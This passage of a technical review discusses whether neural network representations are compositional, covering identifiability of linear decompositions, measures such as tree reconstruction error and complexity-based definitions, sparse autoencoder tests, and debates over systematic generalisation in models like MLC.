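Allowing only linear maps rules out the trivial solutions, but several linear maps may still fit equally well. A decomposition is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling the parts.

### The rotation problem

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the size a of an object in a picture and its brightness b. The two vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. The activation is a(1, 0) + b(0, 1), a sum of two features. Now define

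p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2.

The same activation can also be written as p(1, 1)/√2 + q(1, −1)/√2, where p and q are independent and follow the same bell curve. The cloud of activations looks the same after any rotation, so we cannot tell from the activations alone whether the parts are size and brightness or the mixtures p and q.

Other distributions can remove the ambiguity. If a and b are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cloud is a square, and a linear method can find its sides. Pierre Comon proved a general result of this kind in 1994. But the ambiguity returns if the features can combine non-linearly. One can stretch each feature until it follows a bell curve, rotate the result, and then undo the stretching. This gives two new features that are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both size and brightness.

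Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that such a mixture exists for any two or more independent continuous features. At the time, many researchers hoped to train networks to separate the factors behind images, such as shape and position, without labels. They called this disentanglement. The theorem implies that even if a method found the right factors, a completely mixed set would produce exactly the same images, so the images alone can't determine which set is right.

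Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the strength of the training penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. They concluded that success requires assumptions about the method, which make it settle on one solution, and about the data, which make that solution the right one.

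### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

One such assumption is sparsity. If size and brightness were rarely both nonzero, most activations would lie on one of two lines, and the directions of those lines would be the features. The rotated description would need two numbers for most points instead of one. Recovery works best when the feature directions are well separated, because noise can make nearly parallel directions hard to distinguish. It also requires the true parts to give the sparsest description, which fails when a sparse autoencoder can activate one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square".

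Supervision settles the rotation more directly. When pairs of pictures differ only in size, the differences between their activations all point along (1, 0). *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds of data that researchers have used this way, including contrasting pairs, interventions that change a few factors, and data from several environments. Researchers can also intervene on a trained network's activations. If the later layers use size and ignore brightness, moving an activation along (0, 1) doesn't change the output, but moving it along either of the rotated directions does.

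The data must also contain varied combinations of the parts. If large objects were always bright and small ones always dark, no method could separate size from brightness without further assumptions. Mueller and colleagues note that a couple of exceptions to the correlation between two concepts can be enough in theory.

One can also assume that each activation is a sum of vectors, one per concept. This is a strong assumption, so it would help to have a reason to expect it to hold.

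### Divisibility, transferability and stability

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, offer such a reason. They ask what activations must look like if a model is to handle new combinations of familiar concepts. A concept here is a property with a fixed set of values, such as colour or shape, and a combination gives one value for each concept. The network that turns pictures into activations stays fixed. A linear readout for each concept learns from some of the combinations and then has to classify all of them. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

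- Divisibility: for every combination, there is some point in activation space that the readouts classify as that combination.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone limits how small the space can be. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three two-valued concepts need eight, one for each combination of values. In general, k concepts require at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. Superposition can fit more features than dimensions because it relies on most combinations never occurring.

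The main result concerns concepts with two values, 0 and 1, and readouts trained by gradient descent with the standard classification loss, cross-entropy. The permitted training sets can be all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations. Alternatively, they can be all those made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, that means 513 of the 1,024 combinations, or only 11. If the three requirements hold, the activation for a combination c₁, …, cₖ must be

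z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + uₖ(cₖ),

where uᵢ(cᵢ) is a vector for the value of concept i. Moreover, the differences uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0) for different concepts must be at right angles.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent with this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. In the smaller kind of training set, one combination is the only example of its value for a given concept, so it must lie on the edge of the margin. Every combination is the only example of its value in some permitted set, and stability requires the same boundary for all the sets. All combinations with value 1 therefore lie on one edge and all those with value 0 on the other. Uselis and colleagues then show that changing a concept always moves the activation by the same vector, perpendicular to that concept's boundary. Changing any other concept leaves the activation on the same edge,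 so the vectors for different concepts are at right angles. They also prove the converse, that activations of this form meet the three requirements.

### Two colours and two shapes

With two concepts, let z₀₀ be the activation for a red circle, z₀₁ for a red square, z₁₀ for a blue circle and z₁₁ for a blue square. If activations are sums of a colour vector and a shape vector, then z₁₁ − z₁₀ and z₀₁ − z₀₀ are both the square vector minus the circle vector. So

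z₁₁ − z₁₀ − z₀₁ + z₀₀ = 0.

The four points form a parallelogram, and the right angles make it a rectangle. (The tensor product codes for the four sentences about cats and dogs satisfy the same equation.) A permitted training set is any three of the four points. The table shows what happens for four arrangements in a plane, with the red circle always at (0, 0) and the blue circle at (2, 0):

| Red square | Blue square | Is the equation true? | Readouts trained on three points |
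| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | (2, 1) | yes, a rectangle | always the same, always right |
| (0, 1) | (3, 1) | no | can get the red square wrong |
| (1, 1) | (3, 1) | yes, but no right angles | can get the red square wrong |
| (0, 1) | (2.2, 1) | no, but nearly | always right, boundaries vary slightly |

If the training set leaves out the red square in the second arrangement, the shape readout learns from circles at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and a square at (3, 1). The boundary with the widest margin is the line x + y = 3, midway between (2, 0) and (3, 1), and the red square at (0, 1) falls on the circles' side. The third arrangement satisfies the equation but produces the same boundary and the same mistake, so a sum of parts isn't enough to prevent it with this kind of training.

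The last row shows that readouts can classify every new combination correctly without an exact rectangle. Stability forces the exact shape, and it is the most debatable of the requirements. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. Without it, being able to read every concept with a linear readout implies little about how the activations are built. Uselis and colleagues construct examples in which such readouts are always right, yet a sum of parts explains only 32% of the variation in the activations.

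If the activations are exact sums of their parts, the parts are almost unique. One can add any vector to both colours and subtract it from both shapes without changing the totals, but the difference between red and blue stays fixed. With k concepts of n values each, 1 + k(n − 1) suitably chosen combinations determine all such differences. For four concepts with ten values each, this is 37 of the 10,000 possible combinations. But if the data contain only red circles and blue squares, they determine only z₁₁ − z₀₀, not how much of that vector is due to colour and how much to shape.

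Additive structure lets a researcher estimate vectors for concepts chosen in advance, and it can also show that those concepts are wrong. In the rectangle, suppose we replace shape with "odd", which is true of red squares and blue circles and false of the other two. Colour and oddness together still identify every picture. But the equation fails for these two concepts, because (2, 0) − (2, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, 0) = (0, −2), which isn't zero.

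### CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in three families of vision models. CLIP and SigLIP learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, while DINO learns from pictures alone. The test pictures varied systematically in properties such as an object's shape, colour, size and position. The researchers estimated the vector for each value, such as "red", by averaging the activations for all the pictures with that value. They then computed R² for the sum of these vectors.

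Two adjustments made this test stricter. The first kept only the part of the activation that linear readouts use for the labelled concepts, and the second rescaled that part so that every direction had the same variance. Without rescaling, one dominant concept can inflate R². In an artificial example with no information about the second concept, R² was 0.99 before rescaling and 0.56 after.

The models scored between 0.4 and 0.6 and random baselines between 0.12 and 0.42, and every model beat the baseline for its data set. Sums of parts therefore explain about half of the variation. Uselis and colleagues also tested whether directions for different concepts are perpendicular by measuring the average absolute cosine between them, which would be 0 if they were. It was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained one. Directions for values of the same concept averaged about 0.54.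 Training thus seems to bring the directions for different concepts closer to right angles, though not as close as random vectors with 768 numbers, which would average about 0.03.

Models with a higher R² were also better at classifying new combinations. In the main experiment, the readouts learned from 10% of the combinations and were tested on others. An untrained network had a low R² and low accuracy. The theory predicts this correlation, but it doesn't show that the additive structure causes the better performance, since both could come from better training in general.

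The theorem also describes an unusual situation, in which a network stays fixed while readouts are trained on many different training sets. CLIP was trained once, together with the text vectors that serve as its readouts. The proof covers only two-valued concepts, but most concepts in the experiments had more than two values. The experiments tested only vision models, so it is unknown whether language models have similar scores.

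For sentences such as "cats chase dogs", the bigger limitation is that the framework treats a combination as only a list of values. A picture of a cat on a person and one of a person on a cat contain the same objects. The framework can require a model to recognise both objects in each picture, but not to represent which is on top, or which colour belongs to which of two shapes. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a model should at least be able to tell basic concepts apart. A model could satisfy all their conditions and still confuse subject with object. Roles would have to be added as separate concepts, such as "who is on top", and the theory doesn't explain how these could share a vector for "cat".

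### Tree reconstruction error

R² is one way to put a number on how compositional a code is. An older and more general measure is tree reconstruction error, which Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, introduced. The researcher supplies an analysis of each input into parts, such as ⟨blue, square⟩, a way to combine vectors, written ∗, and a distance δ. The method then searches for the part vectors that make the average of

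δ(z(blue square), blue ∗ square)

over all the inputs as small as possible. What remains is the error. It is zero exactly when the code obeys Montague's rule for the chosen analysis and operation.

If the operation is addition and δ is ordinary distance, the part vectors can reproduce three of the points in the table's second arrangement exactly and miss the fourth by 1. The average error is then ¼, the lowest that any choice of vectors can achieve. The error is zero for the first and third arrangements because the measure ignores angles. Andreas points out that the measure becomes trivial if the operation is unrestricted and every input has its own analysis, a familiar problem with unrestricted maps.

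He tested the measure on vectors for two-word English phrases, with addition as the operation. Phrases such as "application form" and "polo shirt" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. The errors correlated at −0.34 with people's ratings of compositionality for similar phrases, so the measure captures some of what people mean by the term but misses a lot. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the idea to longer phrases in language models. It takes the vectors for the two halves of a phrase from the model itself and fits only the function that combines them. This comes closer to testing whether the model reuses its own parts, because the parts can't be vectors fitted to suit the phrases.

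A low error is not always a good sign. Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks in which a "speaker" described two objects to a "listener" in a made-up code. Pairs whose codes had lower errors showed a smaller gap between performance on familiar and new objects, but they also tended to communicate worse overall, partly because some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw. Such a code trivially has zero error, because if every picture gets the vector v, every colour and every shape can be assigned v/2.

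The error also depends on how easy a code is to decompose in general, so *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) divides it by the error for randomly assigned attributes. A ratio well below 1 is evidence that the chosen attributes fit the code better than arbitrary ones would. The random assignment serves a similar purpose to the control tasks for probes.

### Compositionality as compression

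Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, try to avoid both the trivial codes and the need to supply the parts. Their definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Let Z be a large collection of activations. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z first lists a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each activation and then applies a function f that turns sentences into vectors. If W is the list of sentences, the compositionality of Z is

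C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W),

where K(Z|W) is the length of the shortest program that produces Z when W is given. This covers the length of f and any corrections to its output. The numerator also includes the cost of listing the sentences and describing the language they belong to. A high score requires varied activations that a simple function of the sentences can produce. Nobody chooses the symbols in advance, because they are whichever ones give the shortest program.

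Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates illustrates the formula. Suppose there are 10,000 activations, each for one of the language's hundred sentences, and describing one vector takes 1,000 bits. Listing which sentence goes with each activation takes about 66,000 bits. If each activation is the sum of a name vector and a predicate vector, describing f takes 20 vectors, or 20,000 bits, and C is about 86,000/20,000 = 4.3. If the hundred sentences have unrelated vectors, describing f takes 100,000 bits and C is about 1.7. If every sentence has the same vector, there is nothing to list and C is 1, although this code would score perfectly on tree reconstruction error.

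In this example, the scores also depend on the number of activations. With only 1,000, the first two scores fall to about 1.3 and 1.1, because there are fewer sentences to list while f stays the same. In a case without noise like this one, scores are therefore comparable only for collections of the same size. Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues outline a way to estimate C(Z) with standard machine learning tools but leave a general implementation to later work. For real languages, they use a simpler version in which W is given, so the parts are again supplied in advance.

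A newer definition drops the sentences as well. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, object that earlier measures, including Andreas's, depend on parts supplied from outside or on a restricted way of combining them. They divide an object x into two pieces and find the model that gives the shortest description of each piece and of the whole. Writing these models as m_a, m_b and m_x, they define the new structure in the whole as

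K(m_x | m_a, m_b),

the extra information needed to describe the model of the whole once one has the models of the pieces. For instance, two fragments of a program might each contain the same block of code once. Turning the block into a reusable function saves nothing in either fragment alone, but it shortens the combined program, so the whole has structure that neither piece has. Two unrelated programs placed side by side score about zero.

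This definition is about objects such as strings and images, which the researchers also generate by optimising for a high score. Applied to a set of activations, it could detect recurring patterns. But neither it nor the other measures test whether later layers use the parts.

### Tests with known concepts

Researchers can test a method directly on data with known concepts. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 sentences labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, on these sentences and compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often than chance.

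Each value of a concept was matched to the single latent that correlated best with it. Probes, which learn from the labels, clearly outperformed the autoencoders until the correlation between the two values reached about 0.9. Among the autoencoders, one trained on differences between pairs of activations usually scored best or close to it. Its scores remained steady even when the two values always occurred together, as the theory behind it predicts. The pairs provide a form of supervision that ordinary autoencoders lack.

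Most latents responded to only one concept, but each of the four concepts was spread over many latents. A classifier typically needed about ten latents to reach its best accuracy. The latents contained the information in an accessible form, but recovery was incomplete because they did not match the concepts one to one.

Mueller and colleagues then set the best latent for each value to five times its highest normal activation and measured the effects with probes on the last layer. This usually strengthened the intended value but also changed others. With standard ReLU autoencoders on Pythia-70M, the intended effect averaged about 0.3 times the total effect on the seven to nine values of the other concepts. A typical side effect was therefore smaller than the intended one, but the latents were far from selective. The best type of autoencoder on Pythia-70M reached a ratio of 0.84.

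When the researchers changed two latents at once, they got almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from interactions between latents. Two parts can therefore combine additively even though each influences several concepts. Some of the side effects may be due to the size of the change, since the model does not usually process activations five times above the normal maximum. Even so, a latent's correlation with only one concept is clearly not enough evidence that it is a part one can change on its own.

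In the Othello model, researchers know both what the concepts are and how they fit together. Lee and colleagues trained another factorised probe, which has separate vectors for rows, columns and states instead of one vector per square. Edits to the board worked about as well with this probe as with the earlier two, even when the researchers made several at once. This is probably because all three probes move the activation in similar directions.

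Successful edits therefore can't show whether the model's parts are squares or rows and columns. The row and column vectors had eight numbers each, so each product has 64 numbers, enough to give every square an unrelated vector. Testing whether the model has separate parts for rows would require fitting the probe without some squares, then predicting their directions from the other squares in the same rows and columns, as McCoy and colleagues did with withheld pairs.

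## Whether compositional representations produce systematic behaviour

Researchers look for compositional constituents partly because they hope to predict how a model will handle combinations that were not in its training data. If a network has one vector for "cats" and another for the subject role, it seems it should handle "cats" as the subject of any sentence, but it may use those vectors badly. A network may also give good answers without compositional representations.

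Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that the field confuses the two kinds of systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity was about representations, but most tests in machine learning measure behaviour. Psychologists have long had the same problem. Some animals passed a test of "same" and "different" by responding to how varied a set of items was, without comparing the items. And a child who fails to look for a hidden toy may still know that it exists.

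### Hadley's three levels

How impressive a correct answer is depends on what the system saw in training. Hadley's weak and strong systematicity, which came up with Chalmers's experiment on passives, are two of the three levels that he distinguished in 1994:

- With weak systematicity, a system that has seen "cats chase birds" and "mice chase dogs" can handle "cats chase dogs", where each word keeps a familiar position.
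- Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses, as in "birds know that cats chase dogs", provided that simple sentences in the training data had the same words in the same positions.
- With strong systematicity, the system can handle "dogs chase cats" even if "dogs" had always been an object in training and "cats" a subject.

Vegner and colleagues think that only strong systematicity is close to what people can do, and they find that many benchmarks don't test for it. SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words. In its easiest test, the training commands are a random sample. Even a 2% sample probably contains every word in every position, so this tests only weak systematicity. A harder test leaves out of training every command that contains a certain verb, such as "jump", except the verb on its own.

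Early networks did badly on the harder kinds of test. But Russin and colleagues report that by 2020, networks that kept information about a command's structure separate from information about particular words had reached 78% and even 99% on SCAN. Jasmijn Bastings and others had argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks were enough to do well on SCAN, without structured representations.

COGS, from 2020, requires networks to produce the logical form of English sentences, and it does test strong systematicity, for example by moving a noun from subject to object. Networks at first did badly here too. But when a later version changed the notation of the logical forms without changing their meaning, the same networks did much better on new sentence structures, so some of the failures had come from the notation.

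Hadley's levels are hard to apply to a large language model because few people know what was in its training text. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains an ordinary transformer on a long series of small composition problems.

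In one such problem, "dax" might mean a red disc, "fep" a blue disc and "kiki" a green disc. The examples also show that "dax blicket" means three red discs and "fep blicket" three blue ones. The model then has to work out "kiki blicket", although "kiki" has only appeared alone. Each artificial language has four words for colours and three for operations. The meanings change from one language to the next, across 100,000 languages, so the model can't succeed by memorising that "dax" is red. It receives the examples and the question as a single input, and its weights stay fixed when the language is new.

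Lake and Baroni gave people the same kind of problem without that training. Of the seven models they considered, only MLC was both systematic and flexible. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to resemble people, and the other neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. On new languages from the same family, MLC was almost always right, whereas GPT-4, then a leading language model, scored 58%.

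Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the version of MLC that best matched people had been trained partly on people's answers to this same task. Its resemblance to them is therefore not very surprising.

### Small changes to the task

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested another version, the "algebraic" model, which Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the example sentences and asked it new questions. The test language has three operations. "X thrice" gives X X X, "X surround Y" gives X Y X, and "X after Y" gives Y X.

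They generated 100 random questions and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The model answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

They examined one failure closely. With English words in place of the invented ones, the question is "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that the model had seen only on its own. The answer should be three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. Over 4,320 assignments, the model's answers were as follows:

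| Answer | Examples in a fixed order | Examples shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| correct | 46% | 64% |
| possible if one groups the words differently | 24% | 22% |
| wrong on any reading | 30% | 14% |

The same model had correctly answered "blue surround blue after blue thrice", a question from the original study. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare the model to someone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not the same sentence with other names. The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the original question is six blue discs, which a model can get right without knowing the order. This also makes the original question a poor test of composition.

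Changes that should be irrelevant also affected the results. With the examples in a fixed order, accuracy on the red and blue question was 62% when green was the colour seen only on its own and 16% when yellow was. Shuffling the examples raised accuracy for yellow to 41%, still well below the 76% for red.

Next, Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with other numbers of repetitions. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The model could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, though less reliably for the higher numbers, which had been rarer in training. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or once. A limit on answer length might explain the failure with nine, but not the failure with one. When a language contained a rule outside the range, the model even failed on questions whose answers were among the examples, where it only had to copy.

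They also trained new models. One, trained on shorter and longer rules but none with four repetitions, could not reliably learn a rule with four. Another, trained on all lengths equally often, had difficulty generalising at all.

Nobody has tested people on these variants. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit that people might make the same mistakes but strongly doubt it. It is hard to imagine an adult who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times".

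### Does the challenge still stand?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, had already questioned whether the original test languages were new. If one ignores which word names which colour or operation, 179 of the 200 validation languages have a combination of rules that also occurs in the training data. The model could have memorised these combinations and used the examples only to match each word to its colour or operation.

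Woydt and colleagues also asked a pretrained MLC model every test question ten times. On its three worst of 200 languages, it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The word for "twice" appeared only once in the examples, in a phrase that also contained the word for "thrice", but a careful reader would have suspected that the two words differ. These percentages don't describe MLC in general, because they come from the model's worst languages and this was not the algebraic version that Goodale and Mascarenhas tested.

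Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks have not yet learned systematic composition. They think networks will need internal symbolic representations and the ability to check and correct the rules they infer, which MLC lacks because it answers in one step. They consider language models trained to reason in steps to be important progress.

Goodale and Mascarenhas go further, concluding that current networks with generic architectures neither behave systematically nor explain why minds are systematic. The claim about behaviour is too broad for the evidence, which comes mainly from one model trained on one artificial task. The claim about explanation doesn't depend on the model's errors.

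### Composition without discrete constituents

Russin and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same model. They distinguish learning that changes the network's weights during training from learning that takes place in the activations, when the trained network works out a new language from examples. Learning in the weights may have no tendency towards composition, but it can still produce a network whose learning in the activations has one. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* supports this with networks that learned from examples in the input and combined what they had learned as well as people did, even where training the weights failed.

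On this account, MLC has to learn each new language in its activations, but its weights have already been trained on problems of that kind. That would explain why MLC copes with new languages but not with new kinds of rule, a limit that Lake and Baroni acknowledged. Russin and colleagues suggest that people may be similar, able to combine ideas only in areas for which evolution or experience has prepared them. The missing rule for four repetitions would be a good test of this. If people who had never met such a rule learned it at once, the comparison with MLC would look much weaker, although they might be relying on what they already know about numbers.

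Predicting the next word of ordinary text may have a similar effect to MLC's training, because some passages introduce a new word or function and then combine it with others. On a compositional test from SCAN, GPT-3 was right 16.7% of the time with a standard prompt and 99.7% with prompts that showed intermediate steps and put easier examples first. This difference could be a sign that the ability is fragile, though Russin and colleagues reply that people's performance also depends heavily on instructions.

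In a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma is false. He thinks transformers compute over representations with constituent structure but don't merely implement a Classical system, because they combine vectors by "fuzzy variable binding" in attention rather than joining discrete symbols. The blurred positions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found could be an example of this fuzzy binding. A model that sometimes returns the object in the eleventh clause when it should return the one in the tenth has bound names to objects, but not the way a computer program binds variables to values.

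Millière's view fits the finding that role-filler formulas can replace a language model's activations with little loss of accuracy. Whether it answers Fodor depends, as with TPRs, on whether a Classical system must have discrete symbols. Either way, networks that learn such a mechanism from ordinary text would provide part of the explanation that connectionists lacked in 1990.

### Tests of newer models

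The survey *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models* (McCurdy, Soulos et al., 2024) found that most researchers in this area agreed that neural models had not achieved compositional behaviour and doubted that making them larger would be enough.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pictures on a grid. An object might move down because of its shape, be reflected because of its colour, and grow because of a neighbouring object. The examples showed these changes singly and in pairs, and the model had to combine all three. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters, trained with MLC, clearly beat o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But it had trained on more than 80,000 sets of such problems, while the three language models, which are now old, were given only the twelve examples in each prompt.

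Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, think the usual tests are too easy. In their task, TranSGrid, a model sees two boards of digits and has to find a sequence of moves that turns one into the other. The moves shift rows and columns or rotate small blocks, so a later move can hide or undo an earlier one. They trained seven small transformers on 30 million problems. The largest, with 88 million parameters, solved 80% of ordinary new problems but only 55% of a set with many interacting moves, and 16% of the hardest third.

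The gap also appeared when solutions were no longer than those in training, so length alone didn't cause it. It nearly disappeared when Qi and colleagues limited how much the moves interact, or when they supplied every move but the last. SCAN has both simplifications, since each word contributes its own actions and the command lists them. But TranSGrid also requires search, so a model that knew exactly how the moves combine could still fail to find the right sequence.

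Training data also matter. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) found that Gemma 3-1B and Llama 3-8B became significantly better at predicting program outputs when their fine-tuning data included equivalences between different compositions.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, and results for small or older models are a poor guide to what the strongest ones can do. Even a perfect score from such a model would not show how new the combinations were to it or what representations it used.

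### Parts without systematic behaviour

Word2vec, a method from 2013, gives a simple example of structured codes that don't generalise. It learns a lookup table with one vector for each word in its vocabulary. The vectors have structure, which is why analogies such as the one between "king" and "queen" work. But if "queen" had never occurred in the training text, the table would have no entry for it, even though a researcher could still estimate where its vector would go.

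If a formula correctly predicts representations that were withheld from it, this shows that the representations share parts, but not that the system can build new ones. A table could store a vector for every known sentence, each the sum of a subject vector and a verb vector. A researcher's formula could then correctly predict withheld entries, as McCoy and colleagues did with pairs of words and roles, but the table would still return nothing for a new sentence.

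A network can also encode the variables a task requires but fail to use them. Vegner and colleagues describe an experiment by Kobayashi and others in which a transformer had to combine hidden variables in new ways. The researchers could decode the variables from its activations, but it failed on the new combinations. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

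Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain mathematically why factored codes may not be enough. They start with inputs that have a separate part for each component, pass them through a fixed random network, and train only the final layer. For two components z₁ and z₂, the output on a training example has the form

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂),

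where the last term is a value learned for that particular pair. A new pair has no such value, so the output is just f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂).

Suppose that each component stands for a number from −4 to 4 and the model has to add them. Training covers only pairs that contain a zero. Even here, where a sum is exactly what the task requires, training assigns some of each answer to the pair term, and that share is missing for new pairs. If each component accounts for a share S of the code and the pair accounts for the rest, the answer to a new sum is too small by the factor

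m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where p is how many of the numbers occur in training with every partner. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is two thirds, so the model gives 4 for 4 + 2. If training also covers every pair that contains 1 or −1, p is 3 and the answer rises to about 5.1. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

Other tasks cannot be solved with a sum. Suppose that A and C belong to one team, D and F belong to another, and the model has to say whether two people are teammates. To classify these pairs correctly when all of them are new, the model must give high scores to A with C and D with F, and low scores to A with F and D with C. But if each score is a sum of one value per person, the first two scores have the same total as the last two, so they cannot both be higher. Phillips found essentially the same problem with networks that add a question to a sentence.

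Later layers can also destroy the advantage of a factored code. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that as a random ReLU network gets deeper, its code depends more and more on the whole combination, until it amounts to a lookup table. Uselis and colleagues' theorem ties reliable generalisation to sums of perpendicular parts, but it concerns linear readouts of single concepts, so it doesn't rule out this failure. Lippl and Stachenfeld also found memorisation leaks in three kinds of trained image network, but they didn't test language models.

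### Good performance without parts

Systematic behaviour can also occur without compositional representations. Uselis and colleagues constructed codes that are far from being sums of parts, yet readouts from them identify every new combination. SCAN may be a practical example, if Bastings and colleagues are right that simple tricks are enough to solve it.

Vegner and colleagues give another example, in which Vafa and others trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It was excellent at predicting the next turn, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid. The network had therefore done well on the ordinary test without being systematic.

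A network that passes a sound test of strong systematicity but has no systematic representations would be a more interesting finding. Vegner and colleagues say that such a network would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. It would be difficult to show that a network has no such representations, because one method can miss constituents that are there, for example because they are elsewhere in the network.

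### Looking for parts in the weights

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for parts of a procedure instead of parts of an activation. In one task, a network has to pick the odd one out of four pictures, each with two shapes. In the other three pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network could check "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each picture with a stored template for the combination.

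To find out which, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask that switches off as many of the network's weights as possible while keeping its ability to judge "inside". They then tested the remaining weights alone, and the full network without them. If the network handles the two rules separately, the remaining weights should do well when the odd picture breaks only the "inside" rule and badly when it breaks only the "touching" rule, and the network without them should do the opposite. If it uses a single template, both abilities should suffer equally.

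They tried this on several image networks and on BERT-Small, a language model that had to pick out sentences with agreement errors, such as "the picture by the ministers interest people". Many networks had separate subnetworks for the two checks, though most did not separate them perfectly. Pretraining the language model on ordinary text made the separation more consistent.

Training a mask, like training an alignment map, might create a detector that the network doesn't otherwise use. The removal test reduces this worry. If the mask had merely assembled a detector out of unrelated weights, removing them would be unlikely to damage one ability and spare the other.

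Separate subnetworks don't guarantee correct answers about new combinations. Lepori and colleagues imagine a system that represents colour and shape separately but assigns a low probability to blue things, and so labels a blue circle red. Their result still shows that a method that examines only activations can miss parts. If a network checks "inside" and "touching" with different weights and passes on only the combined result, the activation that holds that result may have no separate direction for either.
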